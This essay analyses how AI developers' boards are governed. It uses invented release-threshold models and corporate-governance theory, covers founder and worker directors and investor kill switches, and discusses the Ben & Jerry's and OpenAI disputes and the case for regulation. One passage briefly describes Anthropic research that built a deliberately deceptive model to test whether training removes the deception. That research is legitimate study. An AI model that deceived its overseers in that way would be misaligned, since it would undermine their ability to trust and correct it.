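Legal duties can also lead a director with no financial stake to decide as if they had one. In a follow-up letter in May 2025, Not for Private Gain (2025) observed that directors chosen by OpenAI's nonprofit would by default have to balance profit against the mission, just like directors chosen by investors. If they favoured profit, the nonprofit could dismiss them, but their successors would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice. OpenAI later accepted a rule that the Group's directors must consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security, which answers the objection for those decisions.

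Others may also overrule a director who has no bias. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, interprets what Microsoft and OpenAI's staff did in 2023 as an example. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues called a kind of failsafe for shareholders. Being overruled doesn't make a director biased, but a company gains much less from an unbiased director whose decisions others overturn.

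### How a stake changes the decision to release a model

A simple example with invented numbers can illustrate how much difference a stake makes. A board must decide whether to release an AI model. With probability p, the release goes wrong and the public suffers a harm H. Otherwise, the public gains a benefit B. If the board holds the model back, neither happens.

A no-stake director who cares only about the public releases the model if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

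(1 − p)B > pH, which means p < B/(B + H)

With B = 1 and H = 9, the threshold is 1/10, so the director releases the model if the chance of disaster is below 10%.

Now suppose that the director has a stake. He or she privately gains g if the release goes well and loses l if it goes wrong, and adds these amounts to the public's:

(1 − p)(B + g) > p(H + l), which means p < (B + g)/(B + g + H + l)

With g = 2 and l = 1, the threshold for the director with a stake is 3/13, or about 23%. The two directors disagree about any release with a risk between 10% and 23%, even though they agree about the facts and about what the release would do to the public. At 15%, the no-stake director expects a net loss of 0.5, while the director with a stake expects a net gain of 1.05.

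The private amounts measure how much the director cares about the money rather than the number of dollars. Setting g at 2 assumes a very selfish director, who gives his or her own gain twice the weight of the whole public benefit. If g were 0.2 and l were 0.1, the threshold would rise only to about 12%.

A stake does not always favour release. It does so only if it raises the threshold:

(B + g)/(B + g + H + l) > B/(B + H)

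Multiplying both sides by the two denominators gives (B + g)(B + H) > B(B + g + H + l). Most of the terms cancel, leaving gH > Bl, or:

g/l > B/H

A stake pushes a director towards release if the ratio of private gain to private loss is higher than the ratio of public benefit to public harm. In the example, the private ratio is 2 and the public ratio is 1/9. If the two ratios were equal, a stake of any size would make no difference.

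In the model, both directors judge the risk correctly. If people also underestimate risks they profit from, the effect is larger. A director who sincerely applies the 10% threshold but believes every risk is half its true size will approve releases with a true risk of up to 20%. If the same director also counts the private gain and loss from the example, the limit rises to about 46%.

### Why limited liability favours release, and when a stake favours caution

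Shareholders have limited liability, so if a company owes more than it owns, its creditors cannot pursue them for the rest. Shareholders can therefore lose no more than the value of their shares, while the harm to the public has no such limit. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, and that its insurance might prove inadequate. Such claims would hurt shareholders, but once the company's assets were used up, the victims would bear the remaining losses.

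Suppose a successful release raises the value of a director's shares by 10% and a disaster makes them worthless. The private loss is then ten times the private gain (g/l = 1/10), so the stake biases the director toward release whenever the public harm is more than ten times the public benefit. The table gives the thresholds for this case and several others.

| Invented case | B | H | g | l | Threshold with no private interest | Threshold with the private interest |
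|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 10% | 23% |
| A disaster wipes out the director's shares | 1 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 10% | 9.4% |
| The same, with eleven times the public harm | 1 | 99 | 2 | 20 | 1% | 2.5% |
| A failure that mostly hurts the company | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 33% | 25% |
| A director without shares who fears blame | 1 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 10% | 6.7% |

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threat of losing everything makes the director with a stake slightly more cautious than the public interest requires. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the same director accepts about two and a half times as much risk as a director with no stake would. So a stake is most likely to make a director favour release in the gravest cases, which Anthropic said it created the Trust to handle.

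The share price has no bearing on the most extreme harm. When thezvi compared Anthropic's shares with its bonds as investments, he remarked that the two would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Directors would have other reasons to fear that outcome, and these would be the same whether or not they held shares.

A financial stake makes a director more cautious when the company would bear an unusually large part of the damage. It can do so if a product leaks customers' data or gives embarrassing answers, since customers can leave and the people harmed know whom to sue. A stake can also make a director more cautious when the company is already so valuable that one more release would raise its share price only a little but a scandal could lower it a lot.

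A loss belongs in l only if it depends on the board's decision, so some threats to the share price affect the vote less than one might expect. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any leading AI developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that damaged its own business. This gives shareholders a reason to want the whole industry to be careful. But if the directors expect a rival to release something equally dangerous whatever they do, holding back their own model will not protect their shares from the backlash. Delay may also lose the company customers, which adds to the directors' private gain from releasing now.

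A director without shares can have private losses too. If the press, the courts or colleagues would blame the director for approving a disastrous release but give no credit for a successful one, then g is zero and l is not, and the director's threshold is always below the public's. In the table's last case, the director refuses any release with a risk above 6.7%, and the public loses the benefit of models with risks between 6.7% and 10%.

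## The case for founders and employees who know the systems

Real directors don't know the probability that a release will go wrong, unlike the two in the invented example. The people who built the model can usually estimate it better than someone who attends a few board meetings a year. Those who want founders and employees to control an AI developer argue that this knowledge matters more than an outsider's neutrality.

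Anthropic made a version of this claim in its prospectus. It called its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as KSL reported, and justified giving them, through an entity called Founder LLC, 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. But the company does not rely on its founders alone, since trustees without shares elect most of its board.

### What insiders know, and what they have given up

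Insiders often learn about a risk while somebody is still working out how to measure it. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described a 2023 meeting at which the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger presented a plan to build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude, the company's model, and test whether standard training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and theoretical physicist, led the meeting. He warned Hubinger not to assume the answer, since ordinary training might destroy naive deception. Hubinger replied that if they found no deception, they might not have tried hard enough to produce it. Kaplan could question the experiment before it began and would know how far to trust a reassuring result, while an outside director might eventually read a summary of the results.

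Outsiders can be experts too. Anthropic said in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it wanted trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. But thezvi thought the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Even an outside safety researcher on a board would not see the company's daily work.

The founders can also point to the jobs they gave up. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei was a vice president of research and Daniela Amodei was vice president of safety and policy. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that Dario left with six colleagues over disagreements about AI safety. All seven founders are still at Anthropic, which the company's prospectus described as unusual for the industry, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους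 επενδυτές*. People who have spent years on a problem, and whose reputations depend on having been right to leave, have reasons besides money to care how it turns out. However, the move later made them very rich, so it is better evidence of their motives in 2020 than of their motives now.

Anthropic has also turned down some business. According to The Straits Times, it limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to develop image and video generators. The Mythos Preview decision is the better evidence of restraint. Anthropic said it skipped image and video to save computing power for its research and safety priorities, but its research also produces the models it sells.

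Insiders can also act faster. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune that Anthropic's managers and investors now also need the agreement of the Trust or the directors it appoints, which in a fast-moving business "can throw sand in the gears" (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Delay can be dangerous if a model already on sale turns out to help attackers and the developer has to withdraw it within hours. But a board can let executives withdraw a model without its approval while still requiring approval before they release one.

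Outsiders have no good way to check the claim that the founders are the right stewards. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* observed that public shareholders have to take it on faith because their votes cannot change the arrangement. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) made the same complaint. Protos also pointed out that Benjamin Mann is not a member of Founder LLC, though he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and people often call him a co-founder, so knowledge and long service are evidently not enough for a share of the founders' control.

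### When insiders should control the board

Economists have studied the same trade-off at ordinary companies. In *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, Harris and Raviv (2008) concluded that shareholders are sometimes better off when insiders control the board, even though the two groups want different things. Their 2005 draft gives the reasoning.

A board has to choose the scale of the firm, s, which could stand for any strategic decision. The best scale is a + q. Insiders learn a in the course of their jobs. Outsiders can learn q, which concerns matters such as conditions outside the firm, but only if they put in the effort. Profit falls with the square of the distance from the best scale:

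profit = π₀ − (s − a − q)²

Outsiders want the scale that maximises profit, a + q. Insiders enjoy running a bigger firm, so they want a + q + b, where b is their bias.

If insiders decide, they overshoot by b, which causes a loss of b². If outsiders decide without knowing a, they have to use its average, and the expected loss is the variance of a. Outsiders who have learned nothing themselves should therefore let insiders decide if b² is smaller than that variance.

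The outsiders could ask the insiders what a is, but insiders who want a bigger firm have a reason to exaggerate, and the outsiders know it. Harris and Raviv show that insiders can then credibly reveal only a range that contains a. As an invented example, suppose a is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12 (a variance of 12) and q is known to be zero. With a bias of 1, insiders can credibly say only whether a is above or below 4. The outsiders then choose the middle of the reported range, which is 2 for "below" and 8 for "above". An insider who knows that a is exactly 4 wants a scale of 5, which is equally far from both, and so gains nothing by lying. As the bias grows, the insiders' reports become less useful.

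| Insiders' bias (b) | What insiders can credibly reveal | Cost if insiders decide | Cost if outsiders decide after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether a is above or below 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | Whether a is above or below 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | Nothing | 16 | 12 |

The firm does better if insiders decide until their bias reaches about 3.5.

Giving outsiders control of the board can work badly, even though they can always hand decisions over to insiders. Harris and Raviv give two reasons. First, outsiders who have learned something hand over decisions less often than would be best for profit. Second, outsiders have less reason to study when they are in control, because they can make decisions without learning anything. When insiders are in control, they ignore outsiders who have learned nothing, so outsiders have to study if they want any influence.

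The results favour outsiders more often than the abstract might suggest. Shareholders prefer outsider control if the bias outweighs the value of either side's information, unless one side's information is so important that the other side would always defer to it. They also prefer outsider control if the two sides' information is about equally important. If the bias is tiny, the side with the more important information should be in control. The case for insider control is strongest if outsiders in charge would always defer to insiders, which in the draft requires the insiders' information to be more than six times as important as the outsiders'. Harris and Raviv expected high-tech startups to fit this case.

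An AI developer's staff may well know six times as much as its outside directors about how a model behaves. It's less clear that they have the same advantage in knowing what happens once hospitals, banks and armies use the model, which also matters when deciding whether to release it.

The model also assumes that the aim is profit. Owning shares then reduces an insider's bias, because the insider cares more about profit and less about running a big firm. If the aim is public safety, owning shares adds to the bias.

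Another assumption in the model is that outsiders are paid only in shares and have no other reason to make an effort. This is awkward for supporters of no-stake directors, because it implies that a director with no stake would never learn anything. Real directors are also motivated by fees, reputation and conscience, but removing the stake may remove one reason to read the safety report carefully.

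Ignorant outsiders can still do some good. Harris and Raviv describe experiments by Gillette and colleagues (2003) in which insiders knew which projects were good but wanted every project approved, while outsiders didn't know but could veto any project. The average project lost money. In the vast majority of cases, only the good projects went ahead, presumably because the insiders saw that if they pushed bad ones, the outsiders would start to veto everything. This depends on the outsiders being willing to use their veto.

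### Why executives tell a watchful board less

Outside directors who keep control depend on what the chief executive tells them. Adams and Ferreira (2007) explain in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* why supervising the chief executive more closely can leave directors knowing less.

A board both advises and monitors the chief executive. The more the chief executive tells the directors, the better their advice will be, but the same information may lower their opinion of the chief executive's ability or help them block a favourite project. This risk grows as the board monitors more closely, so a chief executive who faces a strict board shares less and gets worse advice. Shareholders who foresee this may do better with a board that commits to monitoring less, which Adams and Ferreira call a friendly board.

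According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024), the best kind of board depends on how much the chief executive knows. Shareholders want a slightly friendly board if the chief executive is well informed, because such a board communicates better with him or her, but an aggressive board has strong reasons to gather information for itself. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, add that chief executives can now get private advice from AI, so they need their directors' advice less and share less information with them. Firms respond by making their boards less independent to encourage chief executives to share information again, which also makes chief executives harder to dismiss. The effect is probably strongest at AI developers, whose executives can use new models before anybody else.

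The theory fits part of what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when outside directors came to believe that Altman was not being candid with them. If they were right, he may have told them less because they were inclined to interfere, though that would not excuse his lack of candour.

A friendly board is a poor remedy for safety problems, though. Executives share information with such a board because they want its advice, and the executives of an AI developer may think a retired official or the head of a drug company has little to teach them about dangerous models. The board also gets its information by promising not to use it too aggressively, so it may learn of a danger early enough to stop a release but allow the release anyway.

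Another option is to leave outside directors in control and give them better information. Gilson and Gordon, in *Board 3.0*, suggest that listed companies adopt features of the boards of private-equity-owned companies, partly because directors of listed companies often know too little. The benefit of better information would depend on how biased the insiders are.

### How much bias an insider's knowledge can make up for

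We can extend the threshold model to compare a biased director who knows the risk with an unbiased one who doesn't. As before, a successful release is worth 1 to the public and a disaster is worth −9, so a release with risk p is worth 1 − 10p on average, and the board should release any model with a risk below 10%. Suppose each new model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40%.

An outsider who knows only this spread has to assign every model the average risk of 20%. A release at that risk is worth −1, so the outsider releases nothing. A quarter of the models have risks below 10%, and releasing them would have been worth 0.5 each on average. The outsider therefore loses an average of 0.125 per model compared with the ideal rule.

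An insider knows each model's risk but releases everything below a threshold t, which is above 10% because of his or her stake. The mistakes are the models with risks between 10% and t. They make up (t − 0.1)/0.4 of the total, and each does an average harm of 5(t − 0.1). Multiplying the two gives the insider's average loss:

12.5 × (t − 0.1)²

This equals the outsider's 0.125 when t is 20%. Below that, the biased insider does better than the neutral outsider.

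| Who decides | Releases models with risks below | Share of models released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unbiased director who knows the risk | 10% | 25% | 0 |
| An outsider who knows only the spread | None | 0% | 0.125 |
| An insider with g = 1 and l = 1 | 17% | 42% | 0.056 |
| An insider with g = 2 and l = 1 | 23% | 58% | 0.214 |
| An outsider who knows only whether the risk is above or below 15% | 15% | 38% | 0.031 |

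As before, g is the insider's private gain and l is the private loss. Doubling g from 1 to 2 changes the insider from the better choice to the worse one.

The break-even point for an insider's threshold is twice the ideal threshold, whatever the benefit and harm. This assumes that risks are spread evenly upwards from zero and that the average is too high for an ignorant outsider to release anything. If the ideal threshold is p* and the insider's is t, the outsider's loss is proportional to p*² and the insider's to (t − p*)², and these are equal at t = 2p*. When the public harm was 9, the director whose shares a disaster would wipe out had a threshold of 9.4% and would make almost no mistakes. When the harm was 99, the same director's threshold was 2.5%, more than double the ideal of 1%, so for the gravest risks an outsider who refused everything would do better.

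The assumption that the insider knows the true risk is generous. An unselfish insider who believes every risk is half its true size, and so releases models with true risks of up to 20%, does no better than the outsider who knows nothing.

The outsider's part is unrealistic in the other direction. A real board that knows little seldom refuses everything, and is more likely to accept what the executives recommend. The result is then the same as the insider's. But in the last row of the table, an outside director who learns from an honest test only whether the risk is above or below 15% loses less than the mildly biased insider who knows the risk exactly. A crude measurement is enough to do better than that insider, as long as it doesn't come from people who want a particular answer.

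The value of the insider's knowledge also depends on the range of risks. If risks ran only from 0 to 15%, the ignorant outsider would release everything, since the average would be 7.5%. The insider, with a threshold of 17%, would also release everything and make the same mistakes. The insider's knowledge would be worth nothing because it would never change a decision.

### Directors elected by workers

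Insiders other than founders could also sit on a board. The staff who test a model may know more about its dangers than the founders do. A company could let employees elect some of the directors, a practice with a long history in Germany.

Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, studied a 1994 reform in Germany. The law had required companies of a certain legal type to give workers' representatives a third of their board seats. The reform ended this requirement for companies incorporated after August 1994 but kept it for slightly older ones, so the researchers could compare similar companies on either side of the date. They found no effect on wages. In a summary of the research, Jäger and colleagues added that the representatives did not appear to give workers more bargaining power over pay.

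The effect on investment was larger. Companies with workers on the board had long-term capital stocks 40 to 50% bigger, with no apparent loss of profit for shareholders, according to NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020). This is good evidence against the fear that employees would use board seats to pay themselves at the company's expense. But the study did not measure safety. At an AI developer, more investment would probably mean more computing power and faster progress, which somebody worried about safety might not want.

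These directors are also in a different position from founder-executives. They sit on a supervisory board that appoints the executives and can dismiss them, as NBER's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* explains. They hold a minority of the seats and supervise people who outrank them at work. Dario and Daniela Amodei, by contrast, help supervise a company they run. So the German findings support giving seats to employees more than they support giving control to founders.

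Even an elected employee might not be very independent at an AI developer, where employees hold much of their wealth in company shares. Almost all of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman against the board in 2023. A director they had elected would probably have been under heavy pressure to do the same.

### Developers with no separate guardian

Most AI developers have no guardian, meaning a person or body with the power to put the company's mission before its investors' returns. According to Gioino, Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter counted only three companies that had ever had one within a for-profit business: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. At AI developers without a guardian, safety depends on founders, executives and ordinary boards.

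Meta's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the company's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, likened Anthropic's share classes to Meta's. Meta's record shows how founder control can fail. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue at annual meetings, The Straits Times reported. The case was not about advanced AI, but outside shareholders had warned the company and could not make it act.

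Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, raising about $86 billion at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times. The listing concentrated power in its chief executive, Elon Musk. He also runs the carmaker Tesla, so the complaint that outside directors are only part-time applies to him too. At Anthropic, by contrast, each founder has to persuade at least three others, because any four of the seven can decide how their joint votes are cast.

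Alphabet, Google's parent company, has an ordinary board, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of the votes. Google bought the AI developer DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders later spent years seeking a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. The people who knew the systems best therefore failed to get legal protection against the parent company's control. Without such protection, control goes to whoever holds the votes, and they may not be the people who understand the models.

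Two younger companies, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, come closer to what the argument for insiders recommends, because their founders were researchers and engineers who had worked on advanced models. Sutskever started the first and Murati the second after leaving OpenAI. Neither company adopted a guardian, according to Gioino. Both founders had seen OpenAI's guardian fail while they worked there, and may have concluded that such a body does more harm than good. But founders usually like to keep control and investors usually prefer not to share it with a third party, so they might have made the same choice even without the events of 2023.

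## The case that directors must answer to investors or to the state

An outside director can misread the mission, and a founder can talk himself into a dangerous release. If nobody has the power to correct them, the mistake stands. The arguments for outside directors and for insiders both rest on the assumption that the right people will mostly decide well, so some critics care less about who the directors are than about whom they answer to. The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter make a case for letting investors remove the people who guard a company's mission. Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, think that no company's board can resist the profit motive, so governments must set the rules.

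### Guardians who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call the guardians at OpenAI and Anthropic "agents without principals". An agent acts on behalf of a principal, who can usually reward the agent for good work and dismiss them for bad work. Ordinary directors have shareholders as their principals. A guardian whose mission is to benefit humanity acts on behalf of all people, who have no way to dismiss the guardian.

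Pay doesn't solve the problem either. A company that wants its directors to raise profits can pay them in shares, but nobody can measure how much good an AI developer has done for humanity, so the developer cannot pay directors by results for guarding its mission. Directors with no stake have no financial reason to pursue the mission well or to avoid wasting investors' money.

Critics of guardians usually predict that they will do too little, because the investors, founders and employees around them all want profit. Fried and Reiter accept that this may happen but argue that guardians can also do too much. Anthropic created its Trust because a company can harm people who have no say in its decisions, but guardians can harm investors in the same way. Suppose guardians block a product to spare the public $10 million of expected harm, and this costs investors $1 billion. If the guardians count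 only the harm prevented, they will think they have done well. Some of the investors' loss may fall on pension savers, who are also members of the public.

Fried and Reiter worry most about "double trouble", in which guardians hurt investors and also set back their own mission. They name this danger after the first company where they think it happened.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben & Jerry's is a Vermont ice-cream company known for its progressive politics. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods conglomerate Unilever bought it. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual board for the subsidiary, with nine of the eleven seats going to independent directors who chose their own successors. Only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations,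 while the board was responsible for the company's "social mission" and the integrity of its brand.

For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever, and they say they persuaded it not to close a Vermont factory in 2008. A businessman named Avi Zinger had held a licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there.

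On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the directors publicly disowned that promise. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law forbade a seller to refuse customers in the territories while serving the rest of the country, so Ben & Jerry's could leave the territories only by leaving Israel too.

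More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Zinger sued, and so did some of Unilever's investors. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring to him everything he needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued Unilever the following month, settled in December, and sued again in November 2024.

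Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, by the end of 2025. Magnum then set a nine-year term limit for the independent directors, which disqualified Anuradha Mittal, the board's chair, and two others. The rest resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

Fried and Reiter say the dispute cost Unilever billions of dollars, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The table lists the main losses that they and Gioino report, along with other possible causes of those losses.

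| Loss to Unilever or its investors | Reported size | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in market value in July 2021 | Almost $10 billion | Disappointing results and rising commodity prices in the same week |
| Fall in market value over the following months | $20 billion to $26 billion | Everything else that happened to Unilever in those months |
| Sales of shares and bonds by state pension funds | Almost $1 billion | None, but a sale passes the securities to another owner and does not itself destroy value |
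| Departure of the chief executive, announced in September 2022 | Not a sum of money | A failed bid for a GSK business, and the arrival of an activist investor |
| Promises in the settlement with the directors | At least $25 million over ten years | None |

The two largest figures are the least certain. Unilever was worth about $150 billion before the announcement, so a 6% fall would account for most of the first figure. But the headline of the news article that Fried and Reiter cite for that fall attributed it to commodity prices. They acknowledge that Unilever published poor results around the same time but do not try to separate the two effects. The Reuters headline they cite about the chief executive's departure mentions GSK and the activist investor but not ice cream. The activist, Nelson Peltz, had advised the chief executive to end the boycott, so the dispute may have weakened his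 position without being the main cause of his departure.

Fried also disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. This is a reason to check the paper's interpretation, but it doesn't undermine the dates or the court records.

Even if the dispute caused only a tenth of the first fall, investors lost nearly $1 billion because of directors who lost nothing themselves and whom Unilever had no clear right to dismiss. A loss of that size is enough to support the claim that guardians can impose costs they do not bear.

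### Whether the directors defeated their own aim

The directors seem to have achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They said that selling the ice cream in the territories was inconsistent with the company's values. Zinger had been selling it there under a licence that could lapse, but after the settlement he owned the right to sell it there indefinitely. The directors told the court that they would lose control of the brand through the transfer, so they evidently regarded it as a defeat.

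However, if the directors had done nothing, Zinger would presumably have renewed his licence and the sales they objected to would have continued. The announcement led Unilever to make those sales permanent, which removed the chance that a later board might end them. This is a setback, but a smaller one than "the opposite of their mission" suggests.

The directors also got something in return. In the settlement and a later amendment, Unilever promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from a Palestinian collective or on direct help for the farmers. It also promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. Unilever rejected the first groups she chose, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The directors later alleged that Unilever had also broken the almond promise. Fried and Reiter treat these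 payments as a cost to investors, but for the directors they were a partial success. Fried and Reiter also suggest that "taking a stand" may have mattered more to the directors than winning, in which case the plan did not backfire.

The directors lost because Unilever found a way to sell the Israeli business without them. A supporter of strong guardians could instead conclude that they had too little power, but with more power their mistakes would have done more harm to everyone else.

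Fried and Reiter's best evidence against guardians is how freely these guardians interpreted their instructions. The merger agreement allowed the company's objectives to evolve only in ways consistent with its "historical social mission", which had eleven listed priorities, including sustainability and opposition to growth hormones in milk. The company's articles also called the mission "nonpartisan". A board that could interpret that mission to cover the Israeli-Palestinian conflict would have far more discretion under a mission to benefit humanity.

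Fried and Reiter's other example of double trouble is OpenAI. They believe the directors dismissed Altman in 2023 at least partly over safety. The directors' move ended with Altman back in charge, most of the directors gone, and the researchers most concerned about safety, including Sutskever and Murati, leaving to start rival companies. Fried and Reiter write that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe as a result".

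This example is weaker than the first in some respects. Investors worried for a weekend, but the share sale went ahead at the planned valuation. Murati had wanted Altman back, so her later departure is an odd thing to count as a consequence of the directors' attempt to remove him. But whatever their reasons, the directors left with less influence over OpenAI than they had started with. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors accountable to people with money at risk would have caused either crisis. They are probably right, but such directors might also have failed to act on a real danger.

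The sample is also very small, with two failures among three companies, and its size depends on which companies are counted. Fried and Reiter leave out companies such as Patagonia and Mozilla, which have a mission but no outside investors. They also exclude Hershey, whose controlling trust needs the chocolate company's profits to pay for a school, and the drug company Novo Nordisk, whose foundation spends its dividends on medical research and other good causes. The guardians of those two companies benefit the mission by making money, so they have little reason to fight the investors. Excluding them makes sense, since an AI developer's mission may require it to give up profits, but it leaves very few companies to generalise from.

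### Guardians whom investors can remove

Fried and Reiter propose a "kill switch", such as the shareholders' power to change Anthropic's Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's lawyers did not publish the size of the majority this requires, and whether investors can still use the power after the stock-market listing is a separate question. Fried and Reiter expect the kill switch to work mainly as a threat, because trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will avoid decisions that nearly all investors would consider unreasonable.

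A supermajority requirement protects the guardians from a few angry shareholders. Fried and Reiter think investors would hesitate to use the switch when humanity really was at risk, because most of them would not want a catastrophe and the rest would fear public criticism or government intervention. So they expect investors to remove mainly guardians who behave like the directors of Ben & Jerry's.

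The reply is that investors are most likely to overrule guardians when a lot of money is at stake, which may be when the company needs guardians. In an example with invented numbers, a developer worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would make its shares worthless and cost the public $10 trillion. Holding the model back would cost the investors $20 billion in lost profits.

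For the public, holding it back avoids an expected harm of $100 billion, so the guardians should do it. For the investors, it avoids an expected loss of only $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion) at a cost of $20 billion, so they would do better to remove the guardians and release the model. If V is the company's value, p the chance of disaster and L the cost of holding back, the investors gain from a release whenever

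L > pV

Because of limited liability, the formula does not include the harm to the public, so the investors would make the same choice even if the disaster cost $100 trillion.

Real investors have somewhat broader interests. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose far more than its stake in the developer, and its members would have to live through the disaster. A supermajority is also difficult to assemble. But the investors would have to accept the 1% estimate. If they thought the true figure was closer to zero, the guardians would look just like the unreasonable ones for whom Fried and Reiter designed their argument. Investors who stand to lose $20 billion are poorly placed to judge whether the guardians are being reasonable.

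The switch could also weaken the guardians even if no one used it. Trustees who expected to lose a vote might approve the release to keep their positions, and outsiders would see only that the board agreed with its investors.

Fried and Reiter concede that a kill switch would substantially reduce the guardians' ability to protect society, and they write that they do not know whether fully protected guardians are good for society at OpenAI. Their case for the switch is strongest as advice to investors, or to founders who need investors' money. They do not show that the public is safer with one.

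An article in Lawfare recommended nearly the opposite. It proposed changing the incentives of a developer's internal safety overseers and protecting them from removal, as American law has done for the heads of independent government agencies. That protection would help overseers equally whether they were right or wrong about a danger, so much depends on choosing good people. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who called the selection of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

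ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) explains why a company cannot avoid gambling on its directors by writing better rules. Nobody can foresee every decision a board will face, and a developer with too many fixed constraints could not compete, so the board must keep a lot of discretion. Because outsiders can hardly judge the directors' character, the article concludes that developers need ways to put outside pressure on them.

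### The argument for regulation

Guardians at one or two companies may do little good even if they choose well. Fried and Reiter point out that rivals without guardians would rush to take up any profitable project that a guarded company abandoned. Unlike a kill switch, a law that binds every developer could restrain those rivals.

Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, reached the same conclusion from experience. McCauley had joined OpenAI's board in 2018 and Toner in 2021, and both had been cautiously optimistic that its structure could be a model for other developers. They argued that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI, with a nonprofit's board in charge, but "unfortunately it didn't work". They wanted governments to start building effective rules immediately. TIME (2024) reported that more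 senior officials had sought Toner's advice that year than in any earlier year.

The argument is weakest where it generalizes from one failure to all companies. OpenAI's board had strong legal powers but prepared the dismissal badly, and a structure that fails under one group of directors might work under another. Toner and McCauley were also explaining their own defeat, and Taylor and Summers, who joined the board after them, publicly rejected their account of events. Still, Toner and McCauley had turned down whatever they might have gained from siding with management, and few other people have tried to use a guardian's powers against an AI developer's chief executive.

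Legal scholars have reached similar conclusions without relying on what happened that weekend. Fried and Reiter summarise several of their arguments about how profit can gradually displace a mission:

- *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), in the Harvard Law Review, describes employees paid in shares as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the mission, and suggests that drift towards profit may be inevitable.
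- Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2025), notes that venture capitalists often provide money in stages, so they can press a company to give safety less priority before they pay the next instalment. Partner companies and valuable founders have leverage of their own.
- Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* (2026), argue that directors who represent the public have neither shareholders' support nor money behind them, which makes their influence "largely symbolic".

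On these accounts, a board that needs billions of dollars for its next model will accept a series of conditions that each seem reasonable at the time, so nobody has to dismiss the directors or even disagree with them openly.

OpenAI's later history fits this fairly well. Fried and Reiter cite reporting that the Japanese investor SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI's removing the cap on investors' returns. OpenAI also planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, and dropped that plan only after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Profit pushed the company away from its original structure and public officials preserved part of that structure, roughly as Toner and McCauley would have predicted.

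Anthropic also changed its position in February 2026, when it said it would no longer pause work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. This may be drift, or a sensible admission that a developer pausing alone protects nobody. Either interpretation supports rules that apply to all developers at once.

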